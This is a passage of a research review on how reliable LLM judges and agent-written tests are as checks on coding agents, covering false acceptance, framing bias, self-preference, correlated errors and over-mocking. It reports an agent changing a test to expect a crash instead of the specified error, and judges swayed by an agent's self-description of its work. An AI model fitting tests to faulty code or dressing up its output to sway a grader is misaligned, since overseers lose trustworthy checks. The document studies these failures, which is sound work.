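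With the corrected labels, false rejection fell from 10.6% to 3.7% for the plain verdict and from 16.0% to 5.9% for the full prompt, so nearly two thirds of the apparent error came from wrong labels. However, 29 of the 79 defective programs fail only at a numeric limit, which some teams would not care about. Counting those programs as correct gives rates of 5.0% and 8.7%, and roughly half of the apparent error remains. Farrag treats the corrected figures as a sensitivity check, because the search concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected.

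Asking for an explanation and a fix led the models to reject a net 136 more programs originally labeled correct, but only about 46 of these extra rejections were of programs that survived the search for counterexamples. The rest, roughly two thirds, were warnings about real defects. The longer prompt did make the models wrongly reject more code, but it also seems to have made them better at finding subtle faults.

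In Farrag's data, the six models gave about 474 verdicts on the 79 defective programs under each prompt. The rejection counts before and after the correction imply that the models accepted well over half of these programs with the plain prompt and about 40% with the full one. The same models accepted 1% of programs with planted faults. The true miss rate for defects like those in the 79 programs is probably even higher, since many of the 79 were found only because a reviewer had objected.

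### Why judges miss few faults in one setting and most in another

A test on hardware code gave a result closer to Farrag's main one. *RTLReview-Bench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve current models pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had one correct module and one buggy one, confirmed by simulation. According to Farrag's summary, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, but all except one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

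The strictest hardware reviewer and GPT-6 Astra in the BOBA experiment rejected almost the same share of correct code, 59% and 58%, which wastes work in both settings. But the hardware reviewer's acceptance is much stronger evidence that code is correct. If a judge accepts 41% of correct modules and 3.5% of buggy ones, its acceptance raises confidence that a module is correct from 80% to about 98%. GPT-6 Astra accepted wrong code almost as often as correct code, so its acceptance is almost no evidence of correctness.

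No experiment has isolated the reason for the difference, but one likely reason is how the wrong code was produced. In Farrag's benchmarks, most buggy programs are working functions with a fault inserted, and the fault usually contradicts a short requirement that the reviewer can read in full. In the BOBA experiment, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the wrong submissions followed a test run with no failures. By the time the reviewer saw the code, most of the faults that an agent of similar ability could easily notice were gone.

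The 79 defective programs support this explanation. They were also short functions with written requirements, and the same six models judged them with the same prompts. They differed in that their faults had escaped the benchmark's authors and a stronger round of testing, and the models missed a large share of those faults. The amount of context probably matters as well. A model can often judge a function or a circuit module on its own, while a change to a project may depend on conventions and earlier behaviour spread over many files.

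An unattended loop uses its judge on code that an agent has already tested and treats as finished, so the BOBA figures are probably a better guide to how often the judge will accept wrong code than figures from code with planted faults.

### How wording and order change a verdict

A judge may also react to things unrelated to correctness. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested this on CodeJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,352 pairs of good and bad answers to programming-contest problems. The tasks are writing code, repairing code and predicting the right output for a test. Tests or known outputs determine which answer is good, and the judge has to pick it.

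Zhao and colleagues left both answers unchanged and added a note about each to the prompt, always favouring the first answer or drawing attention to it. They then swapped the two answers and ran the comparison again. An unbiased judge would score the same wherever the good answer appeared. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it compared repairs:

| Description of the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is good | Accuracy when the second answer is good |
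|---|---|---|
| No description | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Refined version of a draft | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 83.6% | 73.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| Preferred by 90% of developers | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| Long and highly detailed | 69.2% | 81.3% |

Changing only the order of the answers shifted the judge's accuracy by about 5 points for repairs and nearly 13 for test outputs. Labelling the first answer a refined version made the judge about 10 points more accurate when that answer was good and 12 points less accurate when it was bad. The label makes the judge favour whichever answer carries it, so in a study that always put the good answer first, it would appear to improve the judge.

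The judge became less likely to choose an answer when the prompt said that most developers preferred it or that it was long. So one cannot correct for bias by assuming that judges favor popular or long answers.

The effects were largest on hard problems. On hard repairs, the "refined" label raised accuracy from 43% to 62% when the labelled answer was good and lowered it from 55% to 37% when it was bad. A plausible reason is that judges rely more on the label when they are less able to tell which answer is right.

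A small model's susceptibility may not carry over to a strong one, but the larger GPT model in the audit was also affected. When a note said that the first answer had rich formatting and entertaining trivia, the model's accuracy on test outputs fell from 77.5% to 62.5%, even though that answer was the good one.

The Qwen percentages need some caution because the general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of inputs. Its accuracy presumably covers only those inputs, and some of the shifts may reflect which ones it answered. The judges in the experiment also chose between two answers, whereas a judge in a loop usually decides whether to accept one. The warning still applies to loops, because agents often describe their own work as refined and carefully reasoned, and a closing message that does so is part of what Claude Code's evaluator reads. The descriptions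 in the audit were not evidence about the code, and an agent can write similar ones as easily for wrong code as for correct code.

### What has improved since 2025

Earlier judges also made both kinds of error. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-Judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano et al., 2025) found that large proprietary models such as GPT-4-turbo were the most reliable. Smaller models often accepted incorrect code, and judges tended to underrate correct code written by people. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2025) compared 26 judges and found that models that reason at length before answering did better than those that do not.

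Farrag's replication allows a rare comparison over time because it can score newer judges on the original programs with the original method, including the wrong labels. With the plain prompt, the models in Jin and Chen's study rejected an average of 41.9% of the programs labelled correct, and Farrag's rejected 14.9%. The share of programs labelled buggy that the judges accepted fell from 11.5% to 6.8%. The settings and system prompts also changed, so the newer models may not account for all of the improvement.

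Stronger models also did better in Farrag's study. Under the full prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate by 1.9 percentage points for Opus and 7.8 for Haiku.

Judges have become better at assessing a fixed set of programs. But the models that write the code have also improved, and their remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in the BOBA experiment, still accepted 77% of the wrong implementations.

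A judge can still be useful in a loop. Anthropic says that a separate grader improved task success by up to 10 percentage points in its internal tests. Such a gain is plausible even for a judge with a modest J, because when a rejection describes a real fault, the agent can fix it. However, the gain does not show how often the grader accepted work that was still wrong.

### Finding a bug and declaring that there is none

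The best evidence for model reviewers concerns the bugs they report. In one of Farrag's cases, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to compute the greatest common divisor. It explained that calling the function on 35 and 21 leads to a call on 14 and 21, which then repeats with the same arguments, so the function never finishes. Anyone can confirm this by running the function on 35 and 21, without trusting the judge.

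In Farrag's results, when a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program under the full prompt, its explanation identified the planted fault 99.5% of the time, according to other models that graded the explanations. Its proposed fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of cases overall and in 85.1% on the two most demanding test suites. Farrag estimates that if a team submitted 100 similar programs, 10 of them buggy, a reviewer with the full prompt would reject 9.9 of the buggy programs and supply working fixes for 9.2. It would also reject 5.3 correct programs, about two more than with the plain prompt, which is a good tradeoff for a developer who reads the explanations.

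Results are more mixed in real projects. Farrag cites *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2025), in which automated reviewers in industry produced useful findings along with faulty reviews and unnecessary edits. In a 2026 study of open-source projects by Lin and colleagues, developers rejected most of the comments that reviewing agents made. People still find serious bugs this way, including some in the Rust compiler that Trail of Bits credits to Codex. A reviewer that is wrong in most of its comments can still be useful if each comment takes little time to check and some of the bugs are serious.

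Checking a comment means running the disputed case on the code as submitted, because a successful run of a rewritten version doesn't show that the original was faulty. In Farrag's study, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed 300 HumanEval programs with permission to execute code. It caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix.

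Jin and Chen's method for filtering out false rejections runs both the reviewer's fix and the original program on the task's tests and on generated inputs. If the two behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works, the method overturns the rejection. In Farrag's replication, this reversed 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, and the false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%. The method also overturned a few correct rejections, which raised the false acceptance rate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

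Among the rejections that the filter upheld, there were 64 cases where the fix and the original gave different answers on an input that the requirement allows. Farrag could therefore check the requirement for the right answer to a specific input, instead of having only the judge's verdict and the label to compare. The requirement supported the fix in 57 cases and the original in 2.

When a judge says that the first version of the bill splitter loses a cent on 1000 split among 3, the loop can run that case and add up the shares. The loop can't check an acceptance this way, because the judge names no case to run.

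A loop could therefore require every rejection to include a failing input and the part of the request that the code violates, and set aside objections that don't reproduce. That would probably save much of the work that strict reviewers waste, though it would also ignore some real faults that the judge noticed but could not demonstrate. It would not catch wrong implementations that the judge accepts, because there is no objection to test.

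## Self-preference and errors that models share

In the BOBA experiment, the lenient reviewers accepted most of the wrong implementations, although other models had written nine tenths of the code they saw. This suggests that models' preference for their own work, a popular explanation for why judges accept wrong code, is not the main problem. Models may also miss errors in each other's code because they would have made the same ones. Anthropic's `/goal` command has a separate model decide when the work is done, which would help a great deal if self-preference were the main problem but helps much less if models share the same errors.

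### Three reasons a model may choose its own code

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Suppose a model wrote version B of the bill splitter, which charges the extra cent to the last payer, and then chooses B over another model's version C, which follows the rule. The style of its own code may have swayed the verdict, which would be self-preference. Or the model may have misread the rule both when it wrote B and when it judged, in which case it would choose B whoever had written it. The second case is a shared error, a mistake that the author and the checker both make, so the check misses it.

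If the model had written C and chosen it over someone else's B, it would also have favoured its own work, but rightly.

Counting how often a model chooses its own answers does not distinguish deserved choices from self-preference or shared error. Identifying the deserved choices requires knowing which answer is correct. Separating self-preference from shared error also requires checking whether the judge accepts a wrong answer that someone else wrote. Essays and summaries have no agreed correct answer, so researchers often use other models' opinions as the standard. But if models share errors, that standard contains the same errors as the judge. Mathematics problems and programs with good tests avoid this problem.

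### Mostly deserved, except when the judge is wrong

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short Python programs. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders, without the models' names, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

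Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it. For programs, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.90. The better models also chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time. On the factual questions and programs, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right between 81% and 89% of the time in such cases.

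Judges did much worse when their own answer was wrong and the other was right. In these comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. On programs, large models did so roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Stronger models were more prone to this than weaker ones, although the trend was less clear for code.

The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and its own answer is the correct one in 96. If it chooses its own answer in 91 of those 96 and in 3 of the other 4, about 97% of its choices in its own favour are correct, but it has still chosen its own answer in 75% of the cases where that answer was wrong. In an unattended loop, the 86% is more worrying because it corresponds to f, the rate at which a check accepts wrong work.

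Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues compared judges that answered immediately, judges that reasoned step by step, and five models trained to reason at length. The models trained to reason at length made this error least often.

By definition, this harmful kind of preference can occur only on tasks the judge itself got wrong. A model that cannot solve a problem is likely to be a poor judge of anyone's solution to it, so the 86% does not show that authorship made a difference.

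### Judges also choose other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, leaving the competing correct answer in place. If the judge chooses the other model's wrong answer as often as its own, its preference doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. They reran four earlier studies this way, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control, and in 44% of the experiments the bias disappeared or reversed.

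These are some of their results for Python programs:

| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0% | −0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

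Averaged over all 11 judges, the probability was about 33%, only about 4 points above the control. The excess was statistically significant for seven of the 11. The four largest excesses in the study were between 19 and 24 points. Three came from large models on mathematics and factual questions, and one came from the small Gemma-2-9B on open-ended instructions. Larger models still tended to favour their own answers more.

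The other model's mistake might be easier to spot than the judge's own, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, and again using only models of similar accuracy. The results were noisier but consistent.

The benefit of reasoning was less consistent. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models. The test used ordinary models instructed to reason, so it does not show whether models trained to reason at length have less of the bias.

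Model judges can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers that two other models had scored as practically equal. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for an arbitrary answer when neither was its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with 42%. Asking the biased judges to compare the answers on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and then take a majority reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Only three of the 100 tasks involved writing code, and the study relies on two models' scores to determine which answers are equally good.

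Rewriting the answers can also reduce self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a self-preference of 18.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, using other models' combined verdicts as the standard. This fell to 7.2 points after another model rewrote all the answers in one style. For code, the nearest equivalent would be to run a formatter and strip the comments, though this would also remove any useful information in them.

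Self-preference is real, but it is modest for most judges and varies widely between models. Most of what earlier studies measured as self-preference was a failure to recognise wrong answers, whoever had written them. That failure is still a problem in a loop, because wrong code does the same damage whether or not the judge wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the self-preference effect to uncertainty. When a judge is guessing, a second judge that guesses independently will catch some of what the first one missed. But a second judge adds nothing if both misread the requirement in the same way.

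### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checks each accept a fraction f of wrong code, and the loop stops only if both accept. Take a random piece of wrong code, and let X be 1 if the first check accepts it and 0 if not. Let Y be the same for the second check. The chance that both accept is the average of XY, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of X and Y. Each average is f. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

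P(both accept wrong code) = f² + ρf(1 − f).

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two checks accept exactly the same wrong code. The table shows the result for f = 0.2. Its last two columns assume that 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and that the checks accept all correct code.

| Correlation ρ | Wrong code that both accept | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct among accepted |
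|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 18 | 97.8% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 27 | 96.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 95.2% |

When the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second check accepts 68% of the wrong code that got past the first, compared with 20% if the errors were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for checks with different error rates, f₁ and f₂:

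f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

Requiring both checks to accept the code never lets through more wrong code than either check would alone, but it can reject more correct code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coding model and a reviewer from the same family are close to the bottom of the table, where the second check adds nothing. They share training data and design, and a reviewer without an external specification can only check the code against itself. How close they are depends on ρ, which has to be measured.

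### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence on people first. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating with one another, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

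Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs shared failures even when they were written in different languages. Of the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

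Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Programs by one Gemini model failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number of inputs on which at least two of the Python programs failed together. The number is the same for Rust and for Pascal. Voting very likely removed the unusual mistakes and left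 the shared one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 contest problems rather than one specification and found the same pattern. The researchers collected solutions from 12 models in five languages and discarded any that failed three basic tests. About 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because some tests are harder than others. A majority vote of five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

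These experiments concern programs that models write, and a model might notice a mistake when reviewing code even if it would have made the same mistake when writing it. Most of the evidence on whether judges share errors comes from tasks other than code.

### Judges that err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. The study also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This gave weaker models too much credit, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had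 made the same mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine model judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

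A panel of judges is the obvious response. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many judges with the same correlation one adds, the total can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

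All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. But identifying the best judge requires labelled data, so a panel may still be sensible for a team that has none.

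Some of these items are ambiguous, and a judge may have had a defensible reason to disagree with the majority. Ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, though, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ in code review.

With three or more judges, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong code, and the errors of every pair have zero correlation. Both judges in any pair then accept 4% of wrong code, but all three could accept anywhere from 0% to 4% of it. If their errors were fully independent, the figure would be 0.8%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring directly how often all the models fail. On a set of mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2% of the questions,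 about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. By contrast, on 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. Shared errors are therefore not inevitable, but someone still has to identify which model is right.

A team with labelled examples can likewise skip ρ and count the wrong outputs that all its judges accept. Without labels, it can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues show two models a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. For code, a team could show two judges two versions of the bill splitter, B and C, that divide 1000 cents differently. The rule allows only one answer, so if both judges accept both versions, they have both accepted wrong code. But if both judges accept version B and reject version C, this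 test cannot show whether they are right or share an error.

### What the usual remedies change

A judge started in a fresh conversation does not see the author's account of its own work, though Claude Code's evaluator still reads that account. A fresh start may also reduce self-preference, but does not remove it. The judges of Chen, Wei and colleagues saw anonymous answers in a fresh prompt, and Roytburg and colleagues still found excess self-preference in some judges with the same setup. A new conversation also does not change how a model tends to read a requirement, so it does little to reduce shared errors.

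New instructions can reduce self-preference, as the comparison on five separate qualities did, but they have had almost no effect on shared errors. Rewording the prompt left Kohli's panel at 2.17 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Nogueira and colleagues found that solutions written under different prompting strategies failed together about as often as solutions written under the same one. These changes affected only wording or style. An instruction that adds a missing requirement is different because it gives the judge new information.

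A judge from another model family didn't write the code, so it cannot favour its own output, but it may still favour similar code. It also tends to make somewhat different mistakes, but this helps little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models on factual claims, using classifiers that read each model's internal activations to judge whether a claim was true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% rather than 9.8%. With another type of classifier, that share was higher across families, at 8.9% rather than 8.4%.

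Under the two-check formula, accuracy can matter more than diversity. Suppose the first judge accepts 20% of wrong code. If a second judge from the same family has the same error rate and a correlation of 0.36 with the first, both accept 9.8% of wrong code. With a judge from another family and a correlation of 0.26, that falls to 8.2%. But if the judge from the other family accepts 30% of wrong code on its own, the two together accept 10.8%, which is worse than the same-family pair. A team could easily make this mistake by replacing a strong model with a weaker one just to avoid self-preference, because most of a strong model's preference for its own work is justified.

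A panel of judges reduces the effect of self-preference, since only one member can have written the code. It also averages out mistakes that few members make, but it helps much less with mistakes that most members make. A stricter voting rule rejects more correct code. If nine independent judges each accept 95% of correct code, all nine will accept it only 63% of the time. When judges tend to make the same mistakes, a unanimous vote rejects less correct code, but it also catches fewer errors.

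None of these remedies changes the request that the models read, and some mistakes come from the request itself, as with the ambiguous angle in the missile specification. If the model writing the code could read "the first payers" in the bill-splitting rule as the first people to settle up, the model reviewing it might too, and so might a whole panel of judges. Adding to the request that 1000 split among 3 people must give 334, 333 and 333, in the order of the list, would rule out that reading for all of them.

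## Tests written from the same understanding as the code

When an agent writes its own test, it chooses the expected result. Suppose it calls the bill splitter with 1000 cents and 3 payers. Comparing the returned list of shares with the expected list requires no judgment, so this step avoids the weaknesses of a model judge. But the expected list is only what the agent believes the specification requires, so a pass shows that the code agrees with that belief on one input.

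### Four ways for wrong code to pass

An agent that misreads the request may base both the code and its tests on that misreading, as when it writes version B along with a test that expects 333, 333, 334. More tests don't help, because the agent works out every expected result from the same wrong rule.

The agent can also copy the expected result from the code. Suppose it writes version A, runs it to split 1000 among 3, sees 333, 333, 333 and puts that list in the test. It may understand the rule but never have applied it to this case. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) points out that tests taken from the code cannot expose a rule that the code gets wrong every time.

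Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, found real cases of this. They examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests for existing projects, and in 75 of them (11.1%) the final tests contained a flawed expected result. One test requires a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π, which is what the project's code returns but is twice the true value. In another run, Codex first tested that missing inputs produced a specific error message, as the code was meant to do. The code instead crashed while subtracting one missing value from another, and Codex changed the test to expect the crash. The agent had to deliver a passing suite without editing the project's code, so it could not fix the faults it found. An agent that can edit the code may write such tests less often.

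Sometimes a test's expected result is right but its input cannot expose an error, as with 900 cents split among 3. A test can also miss an error because its comparison is too loose. Splitting 1000 cents among 3 can expose an error, but versions A, B and C all pass if the test only checks that the result is three whole numbers. Pasternak and colleagues checked for an extreme form of this weakness by replacing the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful. On average, between 8% and 14% of each agent's tests still passed, compared with 11% of human-written tests.

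Finally, the test may replace the code it needs to check with a mock, a stand-in for a real component such as a database or a payment service. Suppose a checkout function splits the bill and then charges each payer's card. The agent's test replaces the splitter with a mock that always returns 334, 333, 333 and checks that the card service receives those three amounts. The test passes whether the project uses version A, B or C, because the real splitter never runs.

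Programmers use mocks to keep tests fast and repeatable, and to avoid side effects such as charging real cards. But a pass is reassuring only if the mock behaves like the component it replaces, and that component may change later. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, counted mocks in 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents introduced new mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching the names used in new test code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". They did not check whether any of the mocks hid a fault.

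### What seeing faulty code does to the tests

If agents take their expectations from the code, they should write worse tests after seeing faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, examined this with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The models wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python problems. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, the researchers chose the one for each task that failed the fewest of the collection's own tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs.

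The study distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it checks an output on which the faulty program and the correct one differ. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. For version A, the test with 900 cents does neither. A test that splits 1000 cents among 3 and expects 333, 333, 333 triggers the fault but doesn't detect it, because the expected result contains the same mistake. If the test expects 334, 333, 333 instead, it does both.

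In the main comparison, the models wrote one group of tests in a conversation that contained the request and the faulty program, presented as the model's own reply. They wrote the other group in a new conversation with only the task description. The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and those written from the description alone detected about 25%. All five models did worse after seeing the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

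The researchers also varied what they gave the models in a fresh conversation. Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered fault detection by 13.2 points on average. Detection was only 1.9 points higher for tests written from both the code and the description than for tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models seem to have relied mainly on the code even when they also had the correct requirement.

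Asking the models to work more carefully did not fix this. The researchers had them summarize the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own draft tests. With each technique, fault detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its drafts and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. The share of code lines that the tests ran didn't explain the difference either.

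Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, even though they detected the most. This suggests that models that had seen the code tried inputs that triggered the faults but often expected the wrong results. Konstantinou and colleagues did not grade the expected results directly, so this is an inference, but the pattern is consistent with models copying their expected results from the code.

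An earlier experiment also suggests that models write worse tests when they see incorrect code. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 older models a task description with either a correct or an incorrect program and asked for tests. On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests had correct expected results when the model saw correct code, compared with 57.1% when it saw incorrect code. On 41 examples from real projects, tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of the bugs, and tests written from the buggy code detected 7.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that model-written tests are better suited to protecting mature code than to checking new code, where they are more likely to "bake in" errors.

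They also found that models were less likely to be misled by code they had written themselves. Asking a different model to write the tests may therefore help little if that model reads the same faulty code first.

The difference between the two conditions is more informative than the low detection rates, because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to catch and did not test any of the strongest models available. Still, the models missed three quarters of the faults even without seeing the code.

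### Measuring tests with planted faults

A common way to measure a test suite is to plant faults in a correct program and count how many the suite catches. Each altered program is a mutant, and a suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills.

Version C of the bill splitter is the correct program here, and its three mutants are version A, version B, and a version D that gives every leftover cent to the first payer. The test that splits 900 among 3 kills none of them, so its score is zero, although it may well run every line of the function. The test that 1000 split among 3 gives 334, 333, 333 kills A and B but not D, because D matches C when there is only one leftover cent. The test that 1001 split among 3 gives 334, 334, 333 kills all three.

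The mutation score relies on the starting program being correct. If the agent starts from version B and copies its expected results from B, its tests may kill nearly every mutant of B. Those tests would reliably detect changes to the code but could not reveal that B was already wrong.

The strongest evidence in favour of agents' tests comes from Pasternak and colleagues, who removed the existing tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three agents to write new ones. The agents' suites killed 72% to 82% of mutants on average, compared with 63% for the human-written tests. The advantage shrank on larger projects, where Codex's tests did about as well as the human-written ones. Because the agents could read and run the projects' code, their tests are valuable for protecting working code against later mistakes, but the result does not show that the agents would have noticed if the code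 had been wrong from the start.

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, measured something closer to what an unattended loop needs. They gave agents a detailed written specification for each of 165 command-line programs, usually more than 5,000 words long, and asked for a complete test suite. The agents could not see the program. The researchers then ran the tests on a reference version of the program and on an average of 74 mutants of it, each of which broke a single requirement. A test is valid if it passes on the reference version, and only valid tests count towards the mutation score. In a separate task, the same agents wrote the programs themselves from the same specifications:

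| Agent's model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Four of the six agents wrote suites in which 88% to 96% of the tests were valid, so they had mostly understood the specifications. But even the best suites missed nearly half of the mutants. Egashira and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about the expected results was the cause by letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program while it wrote tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

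Tests that missed a mutant usually lacked the right input or a strict enough comparison. In one specification, a code-search command accepts several files at once, and a mutant ignored the second file. Opus tested the command with two files and killed the mutant, but Sol tested it with only one and missed it. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus requested that script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the mutant survived.

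Agents also wrote too few tests. Sol's suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%, so the weakness depends partly on how much work the agent does.

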